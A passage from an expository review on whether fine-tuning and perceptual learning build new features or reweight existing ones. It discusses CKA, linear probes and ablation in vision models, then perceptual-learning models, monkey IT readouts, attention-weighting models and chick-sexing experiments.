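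CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The matrix YᵀX compares every unit of one model with every unit of the other. Its squared size equals the sum one gets by multiplying the two image-similarity tables entry by entry, so CKA measures how closely the tables agree. It is 1 when they are the same apart from overall scale.

CKA is useful for locating differences between two networks, but much less useful for identifying what kind of differences they are. Kornblith and colleagues used it to find that networks trained on different image collections had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones.

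Take a layer with 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and let fine-tuning multiply one of them by 10. The numerator is then proportional to 99 + 10², because 99 features match themselves at strength 1 and one matches itself at strength 10. In the denominator, the base model contributes √100 = 10 and the fine-tuned model √(99 + 10⁴), which gives

CKA = (99 + 100) / (10 · √(99 + 10,000)) ≈ 0.20

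The score has fallen from 1 to 0.20, although training added no new features. Any linear readout of the old layer still works on the new one once you divide one of its weights by 10.

Suppose instead that fine-tuning leaves the 100 features unchanged and adds one with the same variance that is uncorrelated with all of them. No linear readout of the base model could have recovered the new feature, yet the CKA score is 100 / (10 · √101), or about 0.995. Using low CKA as the sign of a new feature would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases.

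CKA weights each feature roughly by the square of its variance, so a few strong features can dominate the score. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checked several similarity scores against changes in what networks could do, and found that CKA often tracked them poorly. An older method, Orthogonal Procrustes, did consistently well. It rotates one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Like CKA, though, it reacts to changes in gain, so it can't distinguish reweighted features from new ones.

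Rotation is a different problem because it can change what each unit detects without changing the distance between any two images or what a linear readout can recover. Suppose that one unit responds to stripes (s) and another to yellow (y), and training replaces them with (s + y)/√2 and (s − y)/√2. Each unit now responds to a mixture of the two, but CKA between the old and new representations remains 1. A rotation that mixes all the units of a layer changes what every one of them detects.

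Other changes unrelated to new categories also change the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that stretching all distances can change CKA even if their order, and therefore every image's nearest neighbours, stays the same. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), some pairs of networks compute the same function even though their CKA approaches zero. With few images, the usual CKA estimate can instead be too high, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects with an unbiased estimate.

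Linear regression, which Kornblith and colleagues also discuss, suits the question better. The researcher predicts each fine-tuned feature from a weighted sum of base features and measures what remains unexplained. Nothing remains after the tenfold gain or the rotation, whereas a new feature that is uncorrelated with the base features remains entirely unexplained. A layer with at least as many units as there are images can fit almost anything perfectly, so a layer of 768 units requires many more than 768 images, and the predictions must be checked on images not used in the fit.

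### What single units respond to

A more intuitive approach is to look for units that respond more strongly to the category than to other things. If a unit responds to wrens after fine-tuning and no unit did before, the model may seem to have acquired a wren detector. Network Dissection searches for such units systematically by matching units to labelled regions of images.

Rotation alone can produce a unit that responds to wrens. If the base model spread the difference between wrens and other birds over fifty units, training could gather it onto one without adding any information. That unit counts as a new detector if a readout can use only a single unit, but not if it can use a weighted sum of units.

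The opposite mistake is also possible. In the exactly-one example, a and b each respond to half the kinds of bird in the category and half of those outside it, so neither is selective for the category. The extra unit doesn't respond to any member. A search for units that respond to the category would find nothing at this layer, even though a linear readout there classifies every bird correctly.

Selective units aren't necessary for good performance in real networks either. Freiesleben cites experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that made units more or less selective for classes. Making them less selective could improve accuracy, and making them more selective reduced it. He concludes that networks may well learn human concepts but probably do not store them in individual units.

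### Removing a feature

All of these measurements can pick up information that the model never uses. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. To remove a unit, or "ablate" it, researchers set its response to zero or to its average over many images, then measure how much the model's accuracy on the category drops. They can also ablate a feature that is spread over many units. If v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the layer's list of responses, they replace z with z − (v·z)v, which sets the response along v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

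A large drop shows that the model depends on the removed part, but not that the part is specific to the category, let alone new. In the exactly-one example, removing ReLU(a + b − 1), the unit that made the category possible, leaves the score a + b, which still gets three of the four cases right. Removing the old feature a does more damage. The ReLU unit then never responds, so the score becomes b and the readout gets only two cases right, no better than guessing.

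A small drop in accuracy is hard to interpret too, because other units may carry the same information. Freiesleben reports that in a follow-up to Network Dissection, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one case. He counts this as evidence that the units did not represent the concepts assigned to them. It could also mean that several units carried the same information. Removing those units together would test this.

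Ablation gives better evidence of whether a feature is new when it is combined with regression. A researcher can replace the fine-tuned layer's responses with the best linear prediction of them from the base model's responses, rather than deleting a unit, and leave the rest of the fine-tuned network unchanged. If accuracy holds up, the network can do the task with reweighted old features, while a large drop means it depends on something those features can't provide.

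### Encoding a distinction and having a category

A probe may be able to separate wrens from finches in a network with random weights, but few people would say that the network has a category of wrens. Freiesleben doesn't define concepts but describes what having one involves, including deciding fairly reliably whether it applies to an object and being able to do certain tasks with it. He adds that having a concept comes in degrees, as with a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. In a vision model, three measurable signs would suggest a category: members lie close together, differences are exaggerated at the boundary, and the grouping extends to new members.

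The exactly-one example shows how a layer can encode a distinction without grouping the members. At the layer that contains a, b and the extra unit, a linear readout separates members from non-members. But a bird with only a striped head has the responses (1, 0, 0) and a bird with only a yellow wing has (0, 1, 0). These two members are √2 (about 1.41) apart, while each is only 1 away from a non-member, the bird with neither feature. The next layer can group the members with an ordinary weighted sum, a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 for both kinds of member and 0 for birds with neither feature or both.

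Changing only the gains of a and b could not have done this. If training multiplies a by g and b by h, the two members are √(g² + h²) apart, which is at least as far as either is from the non-members (g or h). For more ordinary categories, changing the gains can be enough to form tight groups. Suppose two species differ by 2 units in plumage, while photographs of the same species differ by up to 6 units in background foliage. Multiplying plumage by 5 and foliage by 0.2 puts the species 10 units apart and photographs of one species at most 1.2 apart. So tight groups after fine-tuning are not by themselves evidence of a new feature.

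Sharpened boundaries are harder to produce by reweighting. A series of images can change gradually from one category to another, like the blended faces in Gureckis and Goldstone's experiment. If the images are evenly spaced along a straight line in the base model's features, any fixed reweighting keeps them evenly spaced. It can make every step longer, but it can't make the step across the boundary longer than the others. If that step has grown relative to the rest, something nonlinear has changed at or below the layer being examined. Real image series will rarely be so regular, so the fine-tuned model's step sizes have to be compared with those that the best reweighting would produce from the base model's actual steps.

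A test of generalisation needs images that differ from the training images in a way that distinguishes the two explanations. If b is absent from every training image, a readout for a and a readout for the exactly-one category give identical outputs in training, and only images containing b will show the difference, because the two outputs are then opposite. Similarly, a model that sorts garden photographs of wrens perfectly may have learned something other than wrens, and testing it on more garden photographs won't reveal this.

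Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe to predict positions, rather than categories, in cartoon scenes of one style, then tested it on scenes in another style with the same kinds of layout. Within a style, the probe's predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.91 for DINOv3 and 0.51 for the random network. Across styles, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23. The advantage from pretraining was about as large across styles as within one, so it can't have come only from patterns peculiar to one style. But the drop to 0.65 shows that a probe's accuracy on familiar images doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on new kinds.

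### What each view predicts

Fixing the layer and using a linear readout makes the disagreement fairly precise. On the reweighting view, each of the fine-tuned model's responses at that layer is a fixed weighted sum of the base model's responses. On the new-category view, at least one response is not such a sum, and the model can't identify the category without it. Both views can be right about the same model at different layers.

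| Test | Prediction if training only reweighted | Prediction if training built a new category |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model | Catches up with the fine-tuned model, given enough images and a weak penalty | Stays behind however many images it gets |
| Similarity of geometry (CKA or representational similarity analysis) | High or low, depending on the gains | High or low, depending on how strong the new feature is |
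| Predicting fine-tuned features from base features | Works on new images | Leaves an unexplained part that separates the category |
| Single units | Gain alone leaves preferences unchanged; mixing can create selective units | Some units may become selective for the category, but the new feature may be spread over many |
| Keeping only what base features predict | Accuracy survives | Accuracy falls |
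| Distances within and between groups | Groups tighten only as far as weighted sums of base features allow | Groups tighten beyond that limit |
| Steps along a series of blended images | Match what the new weights make of the base model's steps | The step across the boundary is larger than that |
| New members of the category | The best base-model readout sorts them about as well | The fine-tuned model sorts them better than any base-model readout |

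Jia and colleagues have already reported part of the data for the first row. On the bird dataset NABirds, a linear readout of the unchanged base model performed clearly worse than full fine-tuning. With many more labelled photographs, this gap should shrink towards zero if fine-tuning reweights existing features, but remain if it forms new categories.

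## Learning a new readout from unchanged features

People might get better at a visual task by changing only the readout, a process psychologists call selective reweighting. *The Dynamics of Perceptual Learning* (Petrov, Dosher and Lu, 2005) uses this idea in a computer model of how people learn to judge the tilt of a striped patch. Unlike most linear probes, the model learns one trial at a time from the same kind of images that people saw, so the researchers could compare its errors and rate of improvement with those of the people.

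### How the model learns

Participants saw a small patch of stripes in a field of noisy texture for 75 milliseconds. They had to ignore the texture and judge whether the stripes leaned 10° to the left or right of vertical. The model receives each image as a grid of grey values and processes it in the following steps.

1. Thirty-five channels respond to the image. Each is tuned to one of seven orientations, spaced 15° apart, and one of five spatial frequencies (how fine the stripes are). The channels imitate cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, and their tuning never changes. Their responses, a₁ to a₃₅, vary a little at random.
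2. The model computes u = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₃₅a₃₅ − b, plus some more random noise. The w's are the weights it will learn, and b is a bias.
3. If u is above zero, the answer is "right". Otherwise it is "left".
4. The model then receives the correct answer as a number F, which is +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left". Each weight moves by 0.0015 × a × F, so the channels that responded most strongly change the most, in the direction of the correct answer.
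5. To keep the weights between −1 and 1, the model multiplies each increase by 1 − w and each decrease by 1 + w.
6. The bias follows a running average of recent answers. After too many "right" answers, b rises and makes the next "right" less likely.

Step 4 is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. Later papers call this the augmented Hebbian reweighting model because it adds the feedback and the adjustable bias to Hebbian learning.

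These rules are enough to pick out the useful channels. Suppose that a channel's average response is R to right-leaning patches and L to left-leaning ones, and that both kinds are equally common. Its weight stops drifting when R(1 − w) equals L(1 + w), which happens at

w = (R − L) / (R + L)

A channel with a response of 0.3 to one kind of patch and 0.1 to the other ends up with a weight of 0.5. If background noise adds 0.1 to both responses, the weight falls to about 0.33. A channel that responds equally to both kinds of patch ends up with a weight of zero, however strongly it responds.

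In the simulations, the weights for the finest stripes shrank because that frequency band contained a lot of noise and almost none of the target. The largest weights went to channels tuned 30° from vertical. These separated left from right more reliably than the 15° channels, even though the 15° channels were closer to the targets and responded to them more.

### What the model explains

Thirteen people each completed 9,600 trials over eight days. The stripes and the question stayed the same throughout, but the experimenters switched the background texture five times between leaning mostly left and mostly right. Petrov and colleagues measured performance with d′, a score for how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart, where 0 means guessing. Average d′ rose from 0.89 in the first block of trials to 1.83 by the end. It dropped temporarily after each switch, and these drops did not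 get smaller with repetition.

The drops suggest that people were using one set of weights for both backgrounds. If they had learned a separate set for each, their performance should soon have stopped dropping when a familiar background returned. In the model, a left-leaning background adds noise to the left-leaning channels, and their weights fall. When the background switches, the noise moves to the other channels, and the model performs worse until its weights adjust.

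The model also reproduces an odd result. Raising the patch's contrast improved people's accuracy from about 47% to 87% when the patch leaned the opposite way from the background, but lowered it from about 85% to 79% when both leaned the same way. In the model, a background that leans the same way as the patch has already driven the channels on that side close to their maximum. A stronger patch can add little there, but some of its effect spills over into the channels on the other side, which count towards the wrong answer.

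With six parameters fitted to the data, the model accounted for 88% of the variation in the 96 average d′ scores. A curve designed only to describe the scores accounted for 94%. So reweighting alone can produce this learning, though a good fit doesn't show that people learned this way.

To test whether sharper tuning could explain the learning instead, Petrov and colleagues fixed the model's weights at their starting pattern and tuned the most relevant channels more narrowly. The model's performance improved by less than 10%, whereas the participants' d′ had more than doubled. This counts against sharper tuning as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out other changes to the features. The task also suited a weighted sum because left- and right-leaning patches were, as the researchers confirmed, close to linearly separable in the 35 channels. They left open whether people can learn perceptual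 categories that aren't linearly separable. Their model couldn't learn a category such as birds with exactly one of two markings unless one of its fixed channels already encoded that combination.

Later work extended the approach. People can improve without being told whether they were right, and *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (2016) models this by using the learner's own confidence in place of feedback. In *Modeling mechanisms of perceptual learning with augmented Hebbian re-weighting*, Lu, Liu and Dosher (2009) applied the original model to two improvements they had consistently found after practice with noisy images: a stronger response to the stimulus and better exclusion of the noise. In the model, both result from reweighting stable features, so a stronger effective signal after training does not by itself show that the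 early features have changed.

### Why practice is often specific

Practice at judging lines of one orientation often helps little with perpendicular lines, and practice in one part of the visual field may not help in another. Researchers long took this specificity as a sign that training had changed V1, where cells respond to particular orientations in small regions of the visual field.

Reweighting also predicts that learning will be specific to the trained stimuli. Each weight belongs to a connection from one channel, and the rule in step 4 leaves that weight unchanged if the channel does not respond during training. A new stimulus that activates different channels therefore relies on untrained weights. This means specificity can't distinguish the two explanations when the trained and untrained stimuli activate separate cells, which Petrov and colleagues argue was true of most of the classic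 experiments.

Experiments are more informative when two tasks depend on the same features. Petrov and colleagues cite one by Crist and colleagues (1997) in which practice improved vernier judgements (whether two lines are exactly aligned) by 65% but had little effect on judgements of orientation. Both tasks probably rely on the same orientation-tuned cells. If practice had improved those cells, it should have helped with both tasks, whereas learning a new readout for one task need not help with the other.

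Recordings from monkeys give some direct evidence that learning can change how features are read out without changing the features themselves. Xiong, Zhang and Yu (2016), in *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity*, describe an experiment by Law and Gold in which monkeys learned to judge the direction of motion. As the monkeys learned, responses changed in the lateral intraparietal area, which helps turn information about motion into a choice of where to look, but not in the area that represents motion direction.

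The evidence from early visual areas is less consistent. Three teams recorded from V1 in monkeys after extensive practice, and all found that basic properties, such as which part of the image a cell responds to, were much the same in trained and untrained cells. But Schoups and colleagues (2001) found sharper tuning in V1 cells that preferred orientations 12° to 20° away from the trained one. Ghose, Yang and Maunsell (2002) looked for this change and did not find it. Yang and Maunsell (2004) found slightly sharper tuning in V4, an area further along the visual pathway.

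These changes make it hard to maintain that early features always stay fixed, but they are small. Petrov and colleagues put the narrowing at about 30% for the affected V1 cells and 13% for those in V4, while the smallest differences the monkeys could detect shrank at least tenfold. Even an ideal readout of the sharper cells would not improve detection that much, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the sharpening.

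Sharper tuning in V1 may not require changed connections within V1. *Top-Down Inputs Enhance Orientation Selectivity in Neurons of the Primary Visual Cortex* (Moldakarimov, Bazhenov and Sejnowski, 2014) simulates a network in which learning alters the feedback from higher areas to V1, which sharpens the tuning of V1 cells. An electrode in V1 would record a changed feature whether learning altered the connections within V1 or only the feedback to it.

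### Transfer after double training

Learning that does transfer is harder for a simple reweighting model to explain. In *Complete Transfer of Perceptual Learning across Retinal Locations Enabled by Double Training*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2008) had people practise one task in one part of the visual field and a different task in another. Hendrickson (2015) reports in *Understanding the Impact of Differentiation and Unitization on the Perceptual Features Learned* that learning then transferred almost perfectly between the two trained locations, but not to untrained ones. Later experiments found that vernier learning can transfer completely to a new location if people also practise an unrelated task there, such as judging the direction of motion.

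Suppose each location has its own channels and its own weights for the vernier task. Practice at judging motion in the new location gives the model no feedback about vernier judgements there, so those weights should not improve. One proposed explanation is that the second task strengthens the link between an already trained decision stage and the visual input from the new location. That would still be a change in the readout, but the 2005 learning rule could not make it.

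Double training doesn't always remove location specificity. It remained in a related task with three dots, and prolonged practice on very difficult trials restored it in the vernier task. A satisfactory model has to explain both outcomes.

*An integrated reweighting theory of perceptual learning* (Dosher, Jeter and colleagues, 2013) kept the assumption that learning consists of reweighting but added a layer of features that do not depend on location. Weights learned from that layer can help anywhere in the visual field, while weights from the location-specific channels help only where practice took place. The amount of transfer depends on how much learning went into each set of weights. In *To Learn or Not to Learn, That is the Question* (2024), Liu, Lyu and colleagues credit this model with producing some transfer, but they think models built for transfer have trouble explaining specificity.

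Liu and colleagues therefore proposed two kinds of learning at different speeds. Fixed filters first extract orientations at each location. A second layer then changes slowly and without labels, strengthening its connections at locations where stimuli keep appearing. Finally, a small convolutional network learns the task quickly from labelled examples. It keeps only the largest response across all locations, so what it learns at one location applies to the others.

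They trained the model on a vernier task at one location and tested it at three others. When only the fast stage could learn, accuracy rose at all four. They then froze that stage and let the slow layer learn. Accuracy stayed high at the trained location but fell almost to chance at the others. When both could learn, learning transferred to the other locations at first, but transferred less as training went on. Jeter and colleagues found in 2010 that people who practised for more sessions also transferred less of what they had learned.

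The model also reproduces double training, but its second task was another vernier judgement, at a new location and orientation. The simulation therefore does not explain how an unrelated task could produce transfer.

By the linear standard, the slow layer in Liu and colleagues' model adds very little that is new, although they describe the slow process as improving the brain's features. Each of the layer's responses is a weighted sum of the original responses to one orientation at different locations, which the model then rescales. Training changes how much each location contributes but doesn't create detectors for combinations of orientations. The fast stage has three trainable convolutional layers, so it is more than a linear readout, even though it is supposed to reuse existing features. The model therefore shows how slow changes before the decision stage can make learning specific, but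 not that people form new features.

### Reading words from monkeys that never learned letters

A more direct test of how much a new readout could achieve is to record an animal's neural features before it has learned a task and fit the readout on a computer. Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020) did this in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, using four macaques that had never been trained on letters. The monkeys looked at letters and four-letter strings and were rewarded only for keeping their eyes still. The researchers recorded from 510 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, and 277 sites in V4, which supplies most of IT's input. Most sites picked up the combined activity of several neurons.

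They then fitted linear readouts for 30 tasks. Twenty tasks were to detect a particular letter, eight were to detect a particular pair of letters, and two were to separate English words from nonsense strings. For the main word task, they used 308 words and 308 nonsense strings. They trained the readout on 90% of these and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every string had been tested.

| Source of the word judgements | Accuracy |
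|---|---|
| Linear readout of 510 IT sites | 76% |
| Linear readout of 277 V4 sites | 57% |
| Six trained baboons (median) | 72% |

In an earlier experiment, Grainger and colleagues had taught the baboons to make the same distinction. About 250 IT sites were enough to equal the baboons' median score, so the advantage over V4 did not depend on having more sites. The IT readout also tended to perform worse on the strings that the baboons found difficult. Its pattern of performance correlated with the baboons' at 0.64, compared with 0.11 for V4. A typical baboon's pattern correlated with that of the other baboons at 0.67.

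No single site was a good word detector. About 10% of the 510 sites responded slightly but reliably more to either words or nonsense. A readout using only these sites did better than one using the same number of other sites, but worse than one using all 510. The information was spread over many weakly informative sites, so a search for word-selective cells could easily have missed it.

These features also encoded more than the individual letters and their positions. Adding up a site's responses to the four letters in their positions predicted its response to the whole string poorly, with a correlation of only 0.29 after correction for noise in the recordings. Rajalingham and colleagues suggest that IT also responds to local combinations of letters. An untrained visual system may therefore already compute some of these combinations, which would let a new readout do more than it could with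 a weighted sum of separate letters.

It is less clear how much the word task depends on such combinations. Every nonsense string had one vowel and three consonants, whereas many four-letter English words have two vowels, so a readout could have done somewhat better just by detecting vowels. The researchers did test letter pairs separately, and IT outperformed V4 on those tasks too.

The experiment shows that IT features never trained on letters can support word recognition at the level of a trained baboon. The recordings came from animals of another species that never learned the task, so they don't show that the baboons learned by changing only a readout. Rajalingham and colleagues expect that learning to read could make IT neurons more selective for letters or letter pairs.

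They repeated the tests on CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual pathway. It had been trained to classify photographs and was not retrained on words. On letters, letter pairs and words in varying sizes and cases, readouts from its last layer performed about as well as readouts from the monkeys' IT, and clearly better than readouts from its earlier layers.

### Readouts and full fine-tuning in vision models

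With networks, unlike in the monkey experiment, researchers can compare a new readout with full fine-tuning of the same base model. The results vary a great deal depending on what the images show. The bird scores given earlier come from Jia and colleagues' 2022 experiments with ViT-Base, which also included flowers, dogs and cars.

| Dataset | Readout only | All weights | Gap in points | Share of the readout's errors removed |
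|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 97.9% | 98.8% | 0.9 | 43% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 85.3% | 87.3% | 2.0 | 14% |
| Stanford Dogs | 86.2% | 89.4% | 3.2 | 23% |
| NABirds | 75.9% | 82.7% | 6.8 | 28% |
| Stanford Cars | 51.3% | 84.5% | 33.2 | 68% |

The old features were nearly sufficient for flowers, but a new readout got barely half the test images right for cars, where the classes are particular makes, models and years. A likely reason is that the base model's original training did little to separate similar cars in its last layer. These figures come from one base model, and the gap could be much smaller for a model whose earlier training included more cars or finer distinctions between them.

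The last column matters because percentage-point gaps can be misleading near the top of the scale. Full fine-tuning gained less than one point on flowers, where few errors remained, but it removed a larger share of the remaining errors there than on either set of birds.

The gap measures how much accuracy improves when training can change the features as well as the readout, for a given base model, set of images and training procedure. As with any failed probe, the base model may encode the distinction too weakly for the readout to use, or only in an earlier layer, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much information the base model lacked.

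On the cars, Jia and colleagues reached 83.6% accuracy with prompt tokens at every layer, within a point of full fine-tuning. The base model's unchanged weights could evidently help compute the features the task needed, even though a readout of the unprompted model couldn't recover enough of them. A large gap between a readout and full fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning had to build its detectors from scratch.

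A small performance gap between training only a new readout and full fine-tuning shows that the base model's last-layer features were nearly sufficient for the task, but full fine-tuning may still have found a different solution. Training adjusts every trainable weight that contributed to an error, including those in early layers, even when a new readout would have been enough. Theoretical work on simplified networks has found conditions in which full fine-tuning distorts features that were already good.

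Suppose a readout of the base model identifies 90% of wrens from the barring on their wings, while a fully fine-tuned model develops a new detector for the stripe over the eye and also identifies 90%. The accuracy gap is zero, even though the fine-tuned model has a feature the base model lacks. The two might disagree about photographs in which leaves hide the wings, but their overall accuracy wouldn't show this. Researchers have to test the fine-tuned model directly to find out what it does, for example by keeping only the part of its activations that the base model's features can predict.

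## Changing how strongly existing features respond

A new readout changes one decision but leaves the features themselves unchanged. A change in gain happens earlier, so it strengthens or weakens the signal to every later stage, including stages unrelated to the trained task. Researchers can therefore test for a gain change by teaching people to sort objects and then giving them a different task, or by recording from their sensory cortex. The channels in Petrov and colleagues' model would show no change in either test, because the model learns only decision weights.

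### Attention as stretching

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, from 1986, describes this kind of attention mathematically. It assumes that people remember individual examples and classify a new object by its similarity to them. In the version that *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* uses, each feature has the value 0 or 1, and the distance between objects i and j is

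d = w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁| + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂| + …

The w's are attention weights, which add up to 1. *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect* gives the general form, which raises each difference to a power r before weighting it and takes the r-th root of the total. Setting r to 1 gives the sum above. The model then converts the distance d into similarity, e^(−cd), where c controls how fast similarity falls as distance grows. The probability of choosing a category is the object's total similarity to that category's stored examples, divided by its total similarity to all stored examples.

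Suppose wrens have raised tails, finches have level ones, and both can be pale or dark. A learner has stored one bird of each of these four types, and c is 4. The table shows what happens when the learner shifts attention from plumage to tails.

| | Equal weights (0.5 each) | Tail 0.9, plumage 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between a pale and a dark wren | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Distance between a pale wren and a pale finch | 0.5 | 0.9 |
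| Similarity of the two wrens | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of the pale wren and pale finch | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Chance of calling a pale wren a wren | 88% | 97% |

With equal weights on tails and plumage, a pale wren is as close to a pale finch as it is to a dark wren. After weight shifts from plumage to tails, the wrens are close together and the finch is far away, although the learner still represents only those two features.

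Because the attention weights add up to 1, raising the weight on tails lowers the weight on plumage. A network can increase its gain on one feature without reducing its gain on another, and people may be able to as well. A review by Folstein's group, *Category Learning Stretches Neural Representations in Visual Cortex*, describes learning as stretching relevant dimensions and shrinking irrelevant ones. But in *Perceptual advantage for category-relevant perceptual dimensions*, people who learned to sort objects by shape or by motion got better at seeing differences in the relevant dimension without getting detectably worse at the other.

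The model's last step is also more powerful than a linear readout, because it can learn the category of birds with exactly one of two markings, which no weighted sum of the markings can define. With equal weights and c at 4, it classifies each of the four types of bird correctly 79% of the time, because each bird is most similar to its own stored example. So a good fit to people's choices doesn't show that a linear readout could make the same choices if features were only strengthened or weakened.

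### Testing the stretch in people

People who have learned to sort objects often become better at seeing differences between the categories. Learning may stretch the dimensions they already use, but the category labels could also explain the improvement. William James suggested in 1890 that names help people tell claret from burgundy because the names differ more than the flavours do. On this account, a learned label becomes part of how a person represents the object, which in effect adds a dimension for category membership.

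George and Oltean (2019), in *Disentangling the effects of attentional weighting and associative mediation in perceptual learning*, designed a test that separates the two explanations. Their patterns varied along three dimensions, each with two values. In the first experiment, a pattern's category depended on the combination of the first two dimensions, just as a bird's category might depend on whether its head and wings match. The third dimension was irrelevant. After training, people saw two patterns in quick succession and judged whether they were the same.

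The important pairs of patterns differed on two dimensions. If both dimensions were relevant, the patterns belonged to the same category, because changing both values preserves a match or mismatch between them. If only one was relevant, they belonged to different categories. Stretching the relevant dimensions should make the first kind of pair easier to tell apart, while labels should help more with the second. Across three experiments, George and Oltean found that attentional weighting affected how similar the patterns looked, but found no evidence that labels did.

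This is useful evidence for reweighting. Learners had to combine the two dimensions somewhere to categorize, but in the same-different task they showed greater sensitivity only to the original dimensions, not to the category itself.

Other experiments suggest that whole dimensions are too coarse a unit. Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning*, trained people to judge whether sweeping tones were fast or slow. The differences in speed started large and gradually shrank in one range of pitches, but were small throughout in the other. On a final test with small differences in both ranges, people did better in the range where training had started with large differences.

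The experimenters told participants at the start that speed was the relevant dimension in both pitch ranges. If learning had only strengthened the response to speed, it should have helped equally in both. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that learning involves something beyond attention to a dimension, such as changed representations or new associations with the answers. A gain change could still produce the result if it applied to narrower channels, such as those for speed within one range of pitches.

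Another assumption of the model is that learners can weight each dimension separately. According to *Categorization training increases the perceptual separability of novel dimensions*, training can make an unfamiliar dimension easier to separate from others. Learners may therefore have to learn to separate a dimension before they can give it more weight.

### What a minute of instruction taught chick sexers

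*Ignore Similarity If You Can* points out that a model based on stored examples classifies exactly as a rule does if its attention weights are optimal, because only the features in the rule then affect the result. Telling someone the rule might therefore replace a lot of trial and error. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried this with chick sexing, which supposedly takes years to learn.

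Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feeding them. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead. Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to see the difference between the sexes in a set of published pictures. He and Shiffrar then observed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. They noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed that this difference was diagnostic.

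A one-page instruction sheet, which took about a minute to read, explained how to find the bead and described male beads as round and female ones as pointed or flat. Novices sorted 18 pictures, half of them showing males, before and after reading the sheet. Another group of novices sorted the pictures twice without it, and five professionals sorted them once.

| Group | First test | Second test |
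|---|---|---|
| Novices given the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices given no instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

The instructed novices beat the professionals, but an earlier researcher had compiled the pictures to show rare and difficult types. After weighting each picture by how common its type is, Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that the professionals would score 84.1% and the instructed novices 89.8%. On live chicks, professionals are right more than 98% of the time. They can change the pressure on the bead to see its shape better, which they can't do with a photograph.

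The novices' mistakes also changed. The correlation between how hard they and the professionals found each picture rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards.

The novices could hardly have built a new detector from a minute of reading. But the experiment recorded only their answers, so it can't show whether they responded more strongly to the bead or read out the same response in a new way. It also doesn't show how the professionals had learned. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide, which is one reason Connolly uses them as an example of learning without insight. Yet some sexers in the 1987 study described males as round and females as pointy.

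The shape of the bead is not enough to sex every chick. The professionals estimated that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time learning extremely rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that these types have their own telltale contours, so the feature that matters depends on what else is present. If so, no single set of attention weights would be right for every chick.

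For categories without one clear contrast, they expected people to combine several cues or compare the object with a typical member. They call rules that join independent features extraordinarily difficult to learn. One of their examples picks out two tanks from a set of drawings by requiring either six wheels and a curved hatch cover or five wheels and a straight one. Attending more to wheels or hatches would not help much, because the category depends on the combination, as it does for birds whose markings have to match.

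Many natural categories lie between these extremes. Several features each provide some evidence, and gain can be spread over all of them. In *Learning optimizes decision templates in the human visual cortex* (2013), people learned to combine information from different parts of noisy images and give more weight to the informative parts. Training also enhanced the processing of shape in the lateral occipital area, a part of visual cortex that helps recognise objects. Even pigeons may attend to more than one feature. *Focused and distributed* fits Nosofsky's model to the birds' choices to test whether they attended to one feature or several, and reports that their attentional profiles varied.

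Chick sexing supports reweighting most strongly for categories where one visible feature is almost enough to identify a member. A bird species with a conspicuous wing bar is like this, but a species that experts recognise only by its proportions may not be.

### Stronger responses in sensory cortex

*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* describes a brain-imaging experiment with objects that varied in shape and motion. When people sorted the objects by motion, those that moved differently produced more distinct activity patterns in visual cortex than those with different shapes did. When people sorted by shape, the result reversed. Because the patterns changed with the task, a temporary change in how strongly existing features respond explains them more naturally than lasting new detectors do.

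The effects of learning can also persist when people are doing something else. In *Category Learning Increases Discriminability of Relevant Object Dimensions in Visual Cortex*, Folstein, Palmeri and Gauthier (2012) measured how well visual cortex distinguished computer-blended cars. They used adaptation, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when a picture resembles the one before it. After people had learned to sort the cars, visual cortex distinguished them better along the relevant dimension than along the irrelevant one, even while people were only judging location.

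Not every experiment finds this effect. Folstein, Gauthier and Palmeri (2012), in *How category learning affects object representations*, describe the earlier evidence as conflicting and report that some sets of blended objects stretch while others do not. When the effect does appear, higher gain, narrower tuning or new detectors could each explain why two cars become more distinct.

*Dynamic categorization rules alter representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found a more local change in people who sorted unfamiliar shapes according to several different boundaries. Their visual cortex represented shapes on opposite sides of the current boundary more distinctly, with the largest changes for shapes close to it. These changes were associated with better performance.

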